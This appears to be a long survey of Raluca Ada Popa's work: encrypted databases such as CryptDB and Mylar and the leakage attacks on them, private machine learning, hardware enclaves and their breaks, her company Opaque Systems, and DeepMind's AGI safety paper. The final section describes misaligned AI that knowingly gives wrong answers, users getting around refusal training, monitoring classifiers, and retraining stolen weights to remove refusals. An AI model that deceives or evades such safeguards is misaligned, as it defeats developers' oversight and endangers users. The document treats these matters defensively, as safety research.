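# Raluca Ada Popa on security for advanced AI systems

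## Databases and web applications that run on encrypted data, 2009 to 2016

Raluca Ada Popa is a computer security researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who designs systems that keep data hidden from the machines that store and process it. She earned her bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), finishing in 2014 with the thesis *Building Practical Systems that Compute on Encrypted Data*. At Berkeley she has helped lead two research groups, the RISELab and its successor, the SkyLab. The Association for Computing Machinery gave her its 2021 Grace Murray Hopper Award, a prize for computer scientists early in their careers. She also co-founded two companies, PreVeil and Opaque Systems, and has led Google DeepMind's team working on security for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

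Most of her research starts from the problem that ordinary software can search, sort and add up records on a server only when they are readable. Anyone who controls the server can then read them too, including an administrator, the cloud provider's staff or an intruder. Popa, Redfield and colleagues (2012), in a magazine version of *CryptDB*, pointed to the theft of at least eight million people's medical records between 2009 and 2011, and to an attack that apparently exposed about 77 million user profiles on Sony's PlayStation Network. Encrypting the disk helps only a little, because the server has to decrypt the data before working on it.

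Any claim to have solved this problem depends on a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what the attacker can see and do, and what must stay protected. A semi-honest attacker watches everything on the server but does not alter the software, while a malicious one may also tamper with it. Leakage is what an attacker can still learn from a system whose data is encrypted, such as which values repeat.

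Popa's later work draws on several tools for computing on data that stays secret. Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on data without decrypting it. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any computation, but in 2011 it was orders of magnitude too slow for practical use. In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. A hardware enclave is a part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's operator. Remote attestation is the hardware's signed proof of which code an enclave is running. Popa's first major system relied mostly on ordinary, fast encryption and accepted some leakage of information in exchange for speed.

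### CryptDB

Popa built CryptDB at MIT with Catherine Redfield, Nickolai Zeldovich and Hari Balakrishnan. It protects databases that applications query in SQL, the standard language for relational databases. SQL queries consist of a small set of basic operations (equality tests, comparisons, sums, joins). For each operation, the team found or devised an encryption scheme that lets the server perform it on encrypted values.

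*CryptDB* (2011), by Popa, Redfield and colleagues, describes two threats. The first is a curious administrator who has full access to the database server, including its memory, but does not change data or queries. The second is an intruder who takes over everything on the server side, including the application. CryptDB protects only confidentiality and does not guarantee that an attacker can't delete or alter records.

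Against the first threat, CryptDB places a trusted proxy between the application and the database server. The proxy holds the master key, and a query passes through it in four steps:

1. The proxy intercepts the query, replaces table and column names with meaningless labels, and encrypts every constant in it.
2. It checks whether the server needs a key to make a column usable for this query, and sends the key if so.
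3. The server runs the encrypted query with its normal software.
4. The proxy decrypts the results and hands them to the application.

The choice of encryption scheme determines both what the server can do and what its operator can find out.

| Scheme | What the server can do | What the operator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Random (RND) | Store and return values | Approximate size |
| Homomorphic (HOM) | Add values | Approximate size |
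| Word search (SEARCH) | Find rows that contain a given word | The number of keywords, and which rows match a search |
| Deterministic (DET) | Test for equality, group, count | Which values repeat, and how often |
| Order-preserving (OPE) | Sort, compare, select a range | The order of the values, as well as repeats |

The homomorphic scheme here supports only addition. Multiplying two ciphertexts (encrypted values) gives an encryption of the sum of the underlying values, HOM(x) · HOM(y) = HOM(x + y). The server can therefore total a salary column without seeing any of the salaries.

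CryptDB's designers did not know in advance which queries an application would send, so they wrapped each value in layers of encryption, with stronger schemes outside and more revealing ones inside. They called each set of layers an "onion", and one value may have separate onions for equality, order, addition and search. The server removes a layer only when a query requires it.

Suppose a clinic keeps a table of patients and a doctor asks for everyone aged 42. The age column starts under random encryption, which gives two 42-year-olds unrelated ciphertexts, so the server cannot find the matching rows. The proxy therefore sends the server the key to this outer layer, and the server removes the layer from every row in the column. Underneath is deterministic encryption, which always turns 42 into the same string, say x7d. The proxy encrypts the doctor's 42 as x7d, the server returns the matching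 rows, and the proxy decrypts them. The server never handles the number 42, but its operator can now count how many rows hold x7d and how many hold each other string, and the column stays in this state after the query. A request for all patients over 65 reveals more, because the server then needs the order-preserving layer, which lets its operator rank every patient by age.

Joins, which match rows across two columns, needed a new construction. CryptDB gives each column its own key so that the server cannot link columns at will. For a value v in a column with key K, the server stores P^(K·F(v)), where P is a public point on an elliptic curve and F is a function whose outputs look random. When a query joins this column to another with key K′, the proxy sends the server the ratio K/K′. The server raises the second column's values to that power, which replaces K′ with K, and can then compare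 the columns without decrypting them.

To address the second threat, the team tied encryption keys to users' passwords. Developers annotate the database to specify who may read what, and a chain of keys links each user's password to the data that user may read. An intruder who controls the whole server side can read the data of everyone logged in during the break-in, but lacks the keys to decrypt anyone else's.

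Popa and colleagues analysed about 126 million queries, collected over ten days from a shared database server at MIT, to see how many real applications could run this way. CryptDB could support 99.5% of the 128,840 columns in use, provided the proxy did some light work such as sorting final results. About 65% of the columns could stay under random encryption, while 27% had to drop to deterministic encryption and 6.6% to order-preserving encryption. The team also encrypted 23 sensitive columns out of 563 in phpBB, a web forum, and throughput fell by 14.5%. About half of that loss came from the off-the-shelf proxy software they built on. When they encrypted all 92 columns of TPC-C, a standard database benchmark, throughput fell by 21 to 26% and the stored data grew to 3.76 times its original size.

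This overhead was low enough to interest industry. According to MIT CSAIL, where the team worked, SAP put CryptDB's design on top of its HANA database, Google's experimental Encrypted BigQuery drew on the 2011 paper, and Microsoft's Always Encrypted lets administrators use random or deterministic encryption on SQL Server columns. Google and Microsoft left out order-preserving encryption, the scheme in the set that reveals the most about the data.

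### Mylar and PreVeil

CryptDB's application server still works on readable data, so a full break-in exposes the data of every logged-in user. Mylar (2014), a web application platform that Popa built with colleagues at MIT, removes that exposure by decrypting data in the user's browser. The server stores only ciphertext for sensitive fields, and the threat model covers attackers with full access to the server, including those who tamper with it.

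Mylar faced two problems that CryptDB did not. A malicious server could send the browser a page that steals the keys, so Mylar checks that the code is authentic before running it. Users also need to share keys without relying on the server to identify each key's owner.

Search was harder because each shared document may have its own key, so a user with access to hundreds of documents would have to send the server hundreds of encrypted search words. *Breaking web applications built on top of encrypted data* (2016), a later paper on the system, describes how it avoids this. The user sends one search token, and the server converts it into a token for each document using a "delta", a value that the user's browser computed when the user first gained access to that document. CryptDB's join is similar in that the server receives a value that lets it convert data from one key to another but not decrypt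 anything.

The team moved six applications to Mylar, changing an average of 36 lines of code in each. In a chat application, throughput fell by 17% and sending a message took 50 milliseconds longer.

Popa co-founded PreVeil, an encrypted email and file-sharing company. As in Mylar, users' devices hold the keys and the server handles ciphertext. A server needs to do far less to store and deliver messages than to query a medical database, so such a service doesn't need the more revealing encryption schemes in CryptDB.

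### The dispute over leakage

Early criticism of CryptDB concerned attackers stronger than a curious database administrator. Akin and Sunar (2014), in *On the Difficulty of Securing Web Applications Using CryptDB*, accepted that it gave sufficient protection against a curious administrator, but showed that in a realistic web application a malicious one could steal information and even become the application's administrator. Popa and colleagues had warned in 2011 that someone able to change data might trick the application into revealing secrets, for instance by altering a user's email address.

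A year later, Naveed, Kamara and Wright (2015) published a more damaging result in *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases*. It was more damaging because it needed a much weaker attacker, one who steals a copy of the encrypted database after the application has run for a while and never sees a query. This attacker also has public statistics about people similar to those in the database.

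Their targets were patient records from 2009, taken from the 200 largest hospitals in a national US sample, plus 200 small ones. For the public statistics, they used either the 2004 edition of the same sample, which covered almost entirely different hospitals, or a public Texas data file. They checked which operations OpenEMR, an open-source medical records application, performs on six of the attributes, and made assumptions about the rest. They simulated the encrypted columns rather than attacking a running copy of CryptDB, but this matters little here because deterministic encryption preserves the frequency of each value.

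The simplest attack on deterministic encryption is frequency analysis, a ninth-century technique in which the attacker matches the most common ciphertext to the most common value in the public data, the second most common to the second, and so on. Naveed and colleagues also tried an optimisation attack, which finds the reordering X that minimises the distance ‖ψ − Xπ‖, where ψ lists the frequencies of the ciphertexts and π those of the public values. With Euclidean distance, the two methods decrypted exactly the same values. The attacker can also match ranks if the encryption preserves order, since a ciphertext larger than 90% of its column probably stands for a value larger than about 90% of the public data.

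The results below are for the large hospitals, with the 2004 data as the attacker's reference.

| Attribute | Recovered from deterministic encryption | Recovered from order-preserving encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality risk | All patients in 99% of hospitals | All patients in every hospital |
| Disease severity | All patients in 51% of hospitals | All patients in every hospital |
| Length of stay | At least 83% of patients in half of hospitals | At least 99.77% of patients in every hospital |
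| Age | At least 10% of patients in 84.5% of hospitals | At least 99% of patients in 82.5% of hospitals |

How much an attacker could learn about patients' ages depends on the encryption layer. After the search for 42-year-olds, an attacker would do rather badly because many ages are about equally common, but after the search for patients over 65, the attacker would have nearly everyone's age. The attack also recovered whether each patient had died, for every patient in every large hospital, because that column has only two values and knowing that most patients survive is enough to tell them apart.

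Popa, Zeldovich and Balakrishnan replied in 2015 with *Guidelines for Using the CryptDB System Securely*. They argued that the hospital study had misused CryptDB by ignoring the need for administrators to mark sensitive columns so that these stay under strong encryption. The 2011 paper does describe such a setting, which lets a developer fix the lowest encryption layer a column may reach, and a training mode that shows in advance which layer each column will end up at. It also states that equality tests reveal "which items repeat in that column (the histogram)".

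Seny Kamara, one of the three attackers, had already answered this line of defence in a blog post, *Attacking Encrypted Database Systems* (2015). Once an administrator marks a column as sensitive, he wrote, the server can no longer query it, and the system then runs SQL only over data that nobody much needed to protect. (The 2011 design does leave a way out, which is to download the column and process it on the trusted side, but this gives up much of the reason for having a database server.)

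Kamara also responded to a claim, reported in *Forbes*, that order-preserving encryption was meant for "high-entropy values", which are hard to guess. He could not find this advice in the CryptDB paper and argued that it would not help anyway. If all 125 possible ages were equally likely, about 604 patients would be enough for every age to appear, and an attacker could then sort the encrypted column and read off the ages. Of the 1,050 hospitals in the data, 827 had more patients than that. The argument works for age, but 125 equally likely values have only about seven bits of entropy, which few cryptographers would call high. The advice would be sound for long random identifiers, because no real table would contain every possible value, but it doesn't cover the fields by which a hospital wants to sort its patients.

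Much of the dispute over CryptDB's security depends on which columns are counted. Popa and colleagues identified 566 sensitive columns in OpenEMR, and 526 of them could stay under random encryption because the application only stores and fetches them. Only 12 had to be lowered to the weaker deterministic encryption and 19 to order-preserving encryption. Naveed and colleagues studied columns of these weaker kinds. Most medical fields therefore leak almost nothing, as CryptDB's designers claimed, but their critics were right that anyone with public statistics can come close to reading the few weakly encrypted ones, which include basic facts about each patient.

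The critics have the better case on the design itself. CryptDB lowers a column's protection automatically unless a developer has forbidden it, so a hospital that installed it without setting such limits would have had roughly the level of protection the study assumed. The 2011 paper also called deterministic encryption "strong security" despite the leak, a description that is hard to reconcile with the hospital results for columns with few possible values. Its evaluation counted how many columns were at each encryption layer but did not test what an attacker could recover from them.

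Grubbs, McPherson and colleagues (2016), in *Breaking Web Applications Built On Top of Encrypted Data*, developed a general method for analysing applications that try to hide data from their own servers, and applied it to Mylar. They considered both servers that only watch and servers that tamper. They found that Popa and Zeldovich's formal definition of security for search across keys does not imply security against either kind, and that applications built on Mylar reveal users' data and queries to both. They also found design flaws that leave Mylar open to active attack whatever the application.

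In the active attack, an attacker creates a document, keeps its key, and gives a user access to it. The user's browser automatically sends the server a delta for that document. From then on, the server can use the delta to convert each of the user's searches into a search under a key the attacker knows, and compare the result with a dictionary of encrypted guesses until a word matches.

Mylar's guarantee excluded this case because it assumed that honest users never have access to a document the adversary controls. That is a strong assumption for an application built for sharing, since people often accept documents and chat invitations from others and have no good way of knowing who is working with the server. Even when it holds, the assumption does little to protect users from a server that only watches. Mylar's designers had acknowledged that the system does not hide access patterns, that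 is, which records a user's requests touch.

Several of Popa's later systems hide which records a search touches. Oblix (2018), a search index that runs inside a hardware enclave, arranges its memory accesses so that they do not depend on what the user looked for. DORY (2020) divides a search over encrypted files among several servers, which hides the matching files from all of them as long as at least one server is not compromised. Both systems need extra computation for every search, which CryptDB was designed to avoid.

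## Machine learning on data that stays secret, 2017 to 2026

CryptDB and Mylar protect data from the server that stores it. Machine learning often involves two or more parties that each have something to keep secret. A hospital may want to run a company's model on a scan when it can't share the scan and the company won't share the model. Several banks may want to train a fraud detector on their combined records without showing those records to each other. From 2017, Popa and her colleagues at Berkeley built systems for both situations, some using only cryptography and others relying on hardware enclaves.

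### Delphi and private prediction

In private prediction, a client has a secret input and a company has a secret model. The client should learn nothing about the model except its output, and the company should learn nothing about the input. *Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2020), with Popa as last author, pointed out that existing services sacrifice one side's privacy, because either the client sends the input to the company or the company puts its model on the client's device.

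Delphi works on convolutional neural networks, a type common in image recognition. These networks alternate between linear layers and activation functions. Linear layers multiply their inputs by the model's weights (its learned numbers) and add up the products. Activation functions then transform each sum. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

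Delphi uses secret sharing for the linear layers, which splits a value into parts that look random on their own and give the value when combined. Suppose the company's weight is 3 and the client's input is 7. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count and −33 becomes 67.

1. Before the client has an input, it picks a random mask, 40, and the server picks its own, 25.
2. The client sends the server a homomorphic encryption of 40. The server computes 3 × 40 − 25 on the ciphertext and returns the result, which the client decrypts as 95.
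3. When the input arrives, the client sends 7 − 40 = 67.
4. The server computes 3 × 67 + 25 = 226, which is 26 modulo 100.
5. The client now has 95 and the server has 26. Together they make 121, or 21, which is 3 × 7.

The server has seen only 67, which could stand for any input because the mask was random. The client has seen only 95, and the server's 25 hides the weight in the same way. For a whole layer with weights M, input x and masks r and s, the client holds Mr − s and the server holds M(x − r) + s, which add up to Mx. All the slow homomorphic encryption happens in step 2, before anyone knows the input, so the live computation is ordinary arithmetic that can run on a graphics processor.

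ReLU is harder, because neither 95 nor 26 alone shows whether the combined value is negative. Delphi uses a garbled circuit, an encrypted version of a small logic circuit that one party prepares and the other runs without seeing the values inside it. According to *SECO* (2024), a later design that builds on Delphi, the server constructs these circuits. In the example, the circuit would add 95 and 26 to get 21 and keep it because it is positive. It would then subtract the client's mask for the next layer (say 60) and output 61 in a form that only the server can decode. The server then starts the next linear layer from 61.

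A garbled circuit works only once, and a mid-sized network needs hundreds of thousands of them for a single prediction. Quadratic functions such as x² require far less work because they need only a multiplication, but networks that use them tend to be less accurate and harder to train. Delphi therefore uses a planner to search for versions of the network that replace as many ReLUs as possible with quadratic functions while keeping accuracy acceptable.

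Mishra and colleagues reported predictions 22 times faster than the best earlier system, with about a ninth of the communication. On ResNet-32, an image classifier, a prediction took roughly four seconds instead of about 82. These figures cover only the live phase. A busy service would also have to prepare masks and circuits fast enough to meet demand, because every query uses up its own set.

### Muse and the dishonest client

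Delphi's guarantee holds if both sides are semi-honest. This is safer to assume of the company than of its clients, who may be numerous, anonymous and interested in copying the model.

*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that a client that cheats can recover a model's weights. In Delphi and similar protocols, the client holds one share of the values that pass between layers, and nothing forces it to return that share unchanged. A client that alters its shares can change the inputs to the inner layers, and the resulting predictions reveal much more about the weights than honest predictions would. The attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that only submits ordinary inputs and looks at the outputs. So a protocol with a correct security proof could make a model easier to steal than a plain prediction service that keeps the model on its own server.

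Muse attaches a kind of cryptographic checksum to the shares. A client with the correct share receives the keys it needs to run a garbled circuit on it, while a client that has changed its share receives useless random values. The live phase is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than in the equivalent semi-honest protocol and uses 1.4 times as much communication. Muse is still 13.4 to 21 times faster than earlier protocols that could withstand malicious clients. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reduced the resources needed for the preparation phase without increasing those needed for the live phase.

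Muse still relies on the server to follow the protocol. A dishonest company might save money by running a worse model than it advertised, and the client would struggle to notice because the model is secret. *Fusion*, by Dong, Weng and colleagues, addresses this by having the client mix its real queries with test samples whose answers it already knows.

Even a perfect protocol can't hide what the answers reveal, so a client who makes enough queries may still be able to train an imitation of the model. A company would also need to limit queries.

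### Helen, Cerebro and joint training

Training involves more parties, each contributing data that the others must not see. In *Helen*, Zheng, Popa and colleagues (2019) called their setting "coopetitive learning" because the organisations cooperate on a model while competing in business. Their threat model allows a malicious attacker to control all but one of the participants, so a hospital that joins does not have to trust any of the others.

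General-purpose secure multi-party computation can train models under this threat model, but it is extremely slow if every record has to go through the joint computation. Helen avoids this by training only linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of the inputs. In ordinary linear regression, the best weights w minimise ‖Xw − y‖², where X has one row per patient and y lists the outcomes. These weights depend on the data only through XᵀX and Xᵀy. If a hospital records 90 measurements per patient, XᵀX is a 90-by-90 table however many patients the hospital has. Each hospital can compute these summaries by itself at normal speed, and only the summaries enter the slow joint protocol. Cryptographic proofs then stop a participant from switching to different summaries partway through.

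With this approach, Helen ran up to five orders of magnitude faster than an existing general framework for secure multi-party computation, but the approach doesn't carry over to neural networks. Helen also can't stop a participant from supplying false data from the start, which could spoil the model for everyone.

*Cerebro* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2021) supports more kinds of model than Helen. Organisations write a learning program in a Python-like language, and a compiler works out an efficient way to run it under secure multi-party computation. Cerebro's main advance over Helen is that users don't need a cryptographer to design a new protocol for each type of model. The participants choose whether to defend against semi-honest or malicious partners, and defending against malicious ones takes more computation. They can also set release policies. A bank, for example, might agree to release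 the joint model only if it beats the model the bank could have trained alone. If the model later turns out to be bad, an audit can check the data each participant committed to at the outset. This gives the others some recourse against false data, which Helen cannot reject.

### The enclave route

Popa's group worked on hardware enclaves before any of these systems. In 2017, Zheng, Dave, Popa and colleagues published Opaque, a research system that runs database queries on Spark SQL, a popular tool for processing data across many machines. The data is readable only inside Intel SGX enclaves. The attacker in Opaque's threat model can control all other software in the cloud, including the operating system, and can watch memory accesses and network traffic.

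Those traffic patterns can reveal information even when every record is encrypted. If the machines group patients by disease, the amount of data each machine receives may show how common each disease is. Opaque has an optional mode that hides these patterns, and the later Oblix hides them for searches. With Opaque's mode off, queries ran between 52% faster and 3.3 times slower than on ordinary Spark SQL. Turning it on added an overhead of 1.6 to 46 times, which was still about a thousand times better than earlier systems that hid the patterns.

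This work became part of MC2, an open-source platform. In the abstract of a talk, *Secure collaborative learning using the MC^2 platform*, Popa describes it as "a framework for secure collaborative computation" that she and her students developed. Her example is healthcare organisations that want to train models on their combined patient data but are not allowed to share it. Each organisation sends its encrypted data to an enclave only after remote attestation. The threat model is close to that of the 2017 Opaque system, except that the participants also distrust one another. The MC2 Project's code repositories include encrypted analytics and a secure version of XGBoost, a widely used method for training decision trees, as well as Delphi, Muse and Cerebro. MC2's main result is usable software that lets organisations run standard methods such as XGBoost without a special protocol for each.

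### Cryptography compared with enclaves

Enclaves are much faster than cryptographic methods, and the difference is largest for big models. Cryptographers have extended private prediction to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and are still working to make it faster. *SecDTD* (2026) speeds up the computation by dropping some of the tokens (pieces of text). BumbleBee, a 2023 system for private prediction with transformers, needed about 14 minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a small language model by current standards. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that turning on the enclave mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7%. The two tests used different hardware, but changing the hardware would not close a gap that large.

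Cryptographic systems and enclaves also require users to trust different things. The cryptographic systems depend on mathematical assumptions, correct software, and a threat model that matches how people behave. Delphi met the first two conditions but not the third, so clients could steal the model. Enclaves require trust in the chip maker, the secrecy of the keys inside each chip, the code that runs in the enclave, and anyone with physical access to the machine.

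Researchers have broken enclaves repeatedly. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack extracted SGX attestation keys using software alone, and Intel issued fixes. Three academic attacks from autumn 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, are harder to repair. Each uses a device that sits between the processor and its memory chips. The parts cost about $50 for Battering RAM and under $1,000 for TEE.fail.

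All three attacks exploit how current server processors encrypt memory. The same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, a weakness CryptDB's deterministic columns share. Intel's first enclaves didn't have this problem, but they could protect only a small amount of memory, and Intel gave up the stronger encryption to cover a whole server's memory. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted attestation keys. With such a key, an attacker can forge the proof that an enclave is genuine, and a customer would then send secrets to an unprotected machine. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines the enclave mode of Nvidia's AI chips.

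Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks of this kind fall outside their threat models. This was consistent with what they had promised, but many customers want protection from the cloud provider, which owns the machines and whose staff can open them. In January 2026, researchers at the German institute CISPA disclosed StackWarp, an attack that needed no physical access. It let someone in control of an AMD server interfere with a protected virtual machine, and AMD released patches. Chip makers can usually patch flaws like StackWarp, whereas the memory encryption is part of the hardware and harder to change.

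Enclaves still offer a lot of protection with little overhead for a hospital that mainly fears remote intruders or a careless administrator. They are a much weaker defence for secrets worth bribing a technician to get, which may well include the weights of a leading AI model.

### Opaque Systems

Popa's company Opaque Systems is named after the 2017 research system. Opal, a more recent research system, is separate from both. The company started in 2019 according to Channel Post MEA's *OPAQUE Acquires Cryptographic AI Technology from TII*, or in 2021 according to SiliconANGLE's *Opaque buys post-quantum cryptographic AI tech from Abu Dhabi’s TII* (2026). Both articles trace it to Berkeley's RISELab.

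Opaque Systems sold what it called confidential AI. SiliconANGLE's *Opaque introduces confidential AI platform with end-to-end privacy and compliance guarantees* (2025) describes this as processing sensitive data in "secure, hardware-attested environments" while proving that the system follows privacy and other policies. In October 2025 the company launched Opaque Studio, a service for building confidential AI agents.

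In February 2026, OPAQUE announced a $24 million funding round led by the investment firm Walden Catalyst (OPAQUE, 2026). The round valued the company at about $300 million and brought its total funding to $55.5 million. In the announcement, OPAQUE listed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, among those that had adopted and endorsed confidential AI.

One new investor was Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. Three months later, Opaque bought cryptographic technology from the council's research arm, the Technology Innovation Institute. According to SiliconANGLE, the purchase added model training with secure multi-party computation and fully homomorphic encryption, as well as protection against future quantum computers. Opaque had grown out of enclave research, and the purchase gave it slower, purely cryptographic tools as well. Opaque claimed that its platform gets companies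 from AI experiments to production "4-5x faster", a marketing figure that does not measure the product's security.

Opaque also worked on standards. In August 2026 it announced TRACE (OPAQUE, 2026), short for Trust, Runtime Attestation, and Compliance Evidence, an open format for hardware-backed records of how an AI system ran. The Linux Foundation lists AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute as TRACE's other backers. The Weight Custody Manifest followed in September. It ties model weights to approved hardware so that a stolen copy should be useless elsewhere. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, noted that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips. Both standards depend on trustworthy attestation, so an attacker with a stolen attestation key could undermine either.

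In October 2026 news outlets reported a deal with Anthropic, but they described it in different ways:

- On 14 October, LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) had Anthropic absorbing Opaque's technology and teams, in order to make the work of AI agents more secure.
- A day later, Georgescu and Cozmei (2026), in *Startup co-fondat de românii Raluca Ada Popa și Ion Stoica*, wrote of an agreement to buy the company, and named Popa and the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica as co-founders.
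- Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, treated the acquisition as complete on 19 October.
- On 22 October, 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得*, reported that Anthropic was taking in the team while Opaque moved towards closing down.

These accounts could all be partly right, since AI companies often buy a start-up for its staff and technology and then end its business. The last account matters most to Opaque's existing customers, who would have to find another supplier. Anthropic is probably more interested in the enclave work than in the cryptography bought in May, because a service that answers millions of people can't take minutes to produce each token.

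## Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety and security

Popa has led the AGI security team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, while keeping her professorship at Berkeley. Stackforce's *Raluca Ada Popa*, a recruiting site's profile and so a weak source, dates her start there to November 2024 and gives her title as principal research scientist, leading security and privacy research as well as the security of Gemini, the company's main family of AI models. TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities*, about a tool she announced in October 2025, called her a senior staff research scientist. The latest dated confirmation of her DeepMind post is a conference programme that listed her under both Google DeepMind and Berkeley for her talk *Securing Gemini from Cyberattack Misuse* on 29 May 2026.

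Popa is one of 30 authors listed on *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), which sets out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent catastrophic harm from very capable AI. An asterisk marks her as one of 23 core contributors, but the author list does not credit anyone with particular sections. Its claims therefore belong to all the authors jointly, even on subjects close to her own research, such as running AI models inside hardware enclaves.

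### What the authors assume

Shah and colleagues plan for "Exceptional AGI", a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. When Google (2025) announced the paper, it defined AGI more loosely as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". A system could meet that definition well before it reached the level in the paper.

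The paper covers only severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. This includes human extinction but not a self-driving car crash, and the authors leave it to society to draw the line in between. Companies can release most technologies in stages and fix problems as they appear, but preparation for a catastrophe has to come before it happens. The authors therefore accept that some of their precautions may turn out to be unnecessary.

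Their plan depends on five assumptions about how AI will develop:

- Developers will keep using today's general approach, in which systems learn from growing amounts of data and computing power.
- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
- Nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
- AI that automates research could speed up its own development.
- Capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps, as long as computing power and research effort also grow gradually.

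*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* favours safeguards that developers can add to current systems quickly, because time may be short. It also proposes that AI help with supervision, because future systems may surpass their supervisors.

The last assumption matters most, because it lets the authors test safeguards on today's models and put off the problem of superintelligence. However, it concerns progress per unit of research effort, not per year. If AI multiplied that effort, capabilities could grow smoothly in this sense and still leave people very little time to react. The authors propose using AI to speed up safety research as well, but they admit it might help capabilities research more.

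### Four kinds of risk

The authors group risks by the kind of safeguard each one needs.

| Risk | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | It gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
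| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing it | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and no single one is at fault | People gradually hand over political and economic decisions to AI |

"Knowingly" is used broadly here to cover any harm whose cause lies in the model or its training, whether or not the model could explain it. A lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned in this sense. If a chatbot jokes about death to someone without knowing they are at a funeral, it has made a mistake.

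Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment rather than mistakes and structural risks. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, to prevent most of the severe mistakes, except in military uses and in AI research that accidentally leads to a dangerous technology. Structural risks often call for new laws or institutions, which one company can't create. Misuse and misalignment both involve an adversary, either the user or the AI system itself, and computer security researchers are used to planning for adversaries.

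### One dangerous capability, step by step

Suppose a future model can find and exploit flaws in power grid software well enough that a small criminal group could use it to cause a long blackout.

The developer starts with threat modelling, working out who might attack a power grid and where a model's help would make the difference. The developer uses this to set a capability threshold, the level at which extra safeguards become necessary. Testers cannot attack a real grid, so they give the model related tasks in a safe environment. They test a version without safeguards and give it tools, because a determined attacker would do the same. One team raised a model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. The developer also leaves a safety margin because a model may improve between tests.

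If the model crosses the threshold, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. A power grid's engineers may need to ask much the same questions as an attacker, so a model that refused all of them would be useless to defenders. Refusal training also has a fairly shallow effect, and users keep finding ways around it. Removing the capability would be safer, but researchers disagree about whether current methods actually remove it.

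Monitoring uses automated classifiers to look for signs of an attack in requests and answers. Classifiers that need little compute can check all the traffic and pass doubtful cases to more capable models or to people. The developer can then block the answer or end the conversation. Stricter monitoring catches more attackers but also interrupts more legitimate users.

The developer could restrict access by offering the full capability only to vetted customers, such as grid operators' security teams, and giving everyone else a more limited version. Shah and colleagues compare this with banks' duty to check who their customers are and watch for unusual activity.

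**Protecting the weights.** Someone who steals a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests and run it without monitoring. The authors therefore want few people to have access, each only for as long as necessary, and only through narrow, well-defended interfaces. They also warn that an attacker may be able to reconstruct parts of a model from its answers, which is related to the problem Popa's Muse system addressed in 2021.

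As a further layer, they propose keeping the weights encrypted even while the model runs, mainly with hardware enclaves. They consider this easier for a finished model than for training, where engineers need to inspect and debug the system. They think cryptographic methods are still too inefficient for large language models. The physical attacks on enclaves described in the previous section came months after the paper and are a serious problem for this proposal.

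**Preparing society.** Defenders can also use AI to repair the grid's software before attackers find the flaws. Popa helped build CodeMender, an AI agent that finds the cause of a security flaw, writes a fix and checks that the fix breaks nothing else. Popa and Flynn (2025) presented it in *Introducing CodeMender*. (Four Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice president of security, also signed the AGI paper.) In six months the project had contributed 72 fixes to open-source software, and human researchers reviewed every one before submission. CodeMender also added safety checks to parts of libwebp, an image library with a flaw that attackers had used against iPhones. According to Popa and Flynn, these checks would have made that flaw impossible to exploit. They did not report how many serious flaws remained in the software CodeMender worked on, so the figures show that the method works but not how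 much safer it made that software.

Finally, in **red-teaming**, testers try to defeat the safeguards. They might take an assumption such as "our classifiers notice requests about grid control software" and look for cases where it fails. Real attackers may put in far more effort, so the testers get advantages such as full knowledge of the defences.

The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. For a weaker model, the developer can argue that it is unable to cause the harm. Once a model has passed the grid tests, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will prevent it, which is much harder. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that although red-teaming can show how difficult a capability is to reach, nobody yet has a good way to turn this into an estimate of overall risk.

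### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind applies the misuse strategy through its Frontier Safety Framework, a company policy first published in May 2024. The latest version Google DeepMind lists is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites the AGI paper for examples of safeguards against misuse and misalignment.

The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could create a heightened risk of severe harm. For each level, it recommends how secure the model's weights should be, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

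| Critical capability | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| Helps actors with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ |
| Gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional severe harm | 2+ |
| Can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a result | 2+ |
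| Has sped up AI development substantially beyond its historical rate | 3 |
| Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

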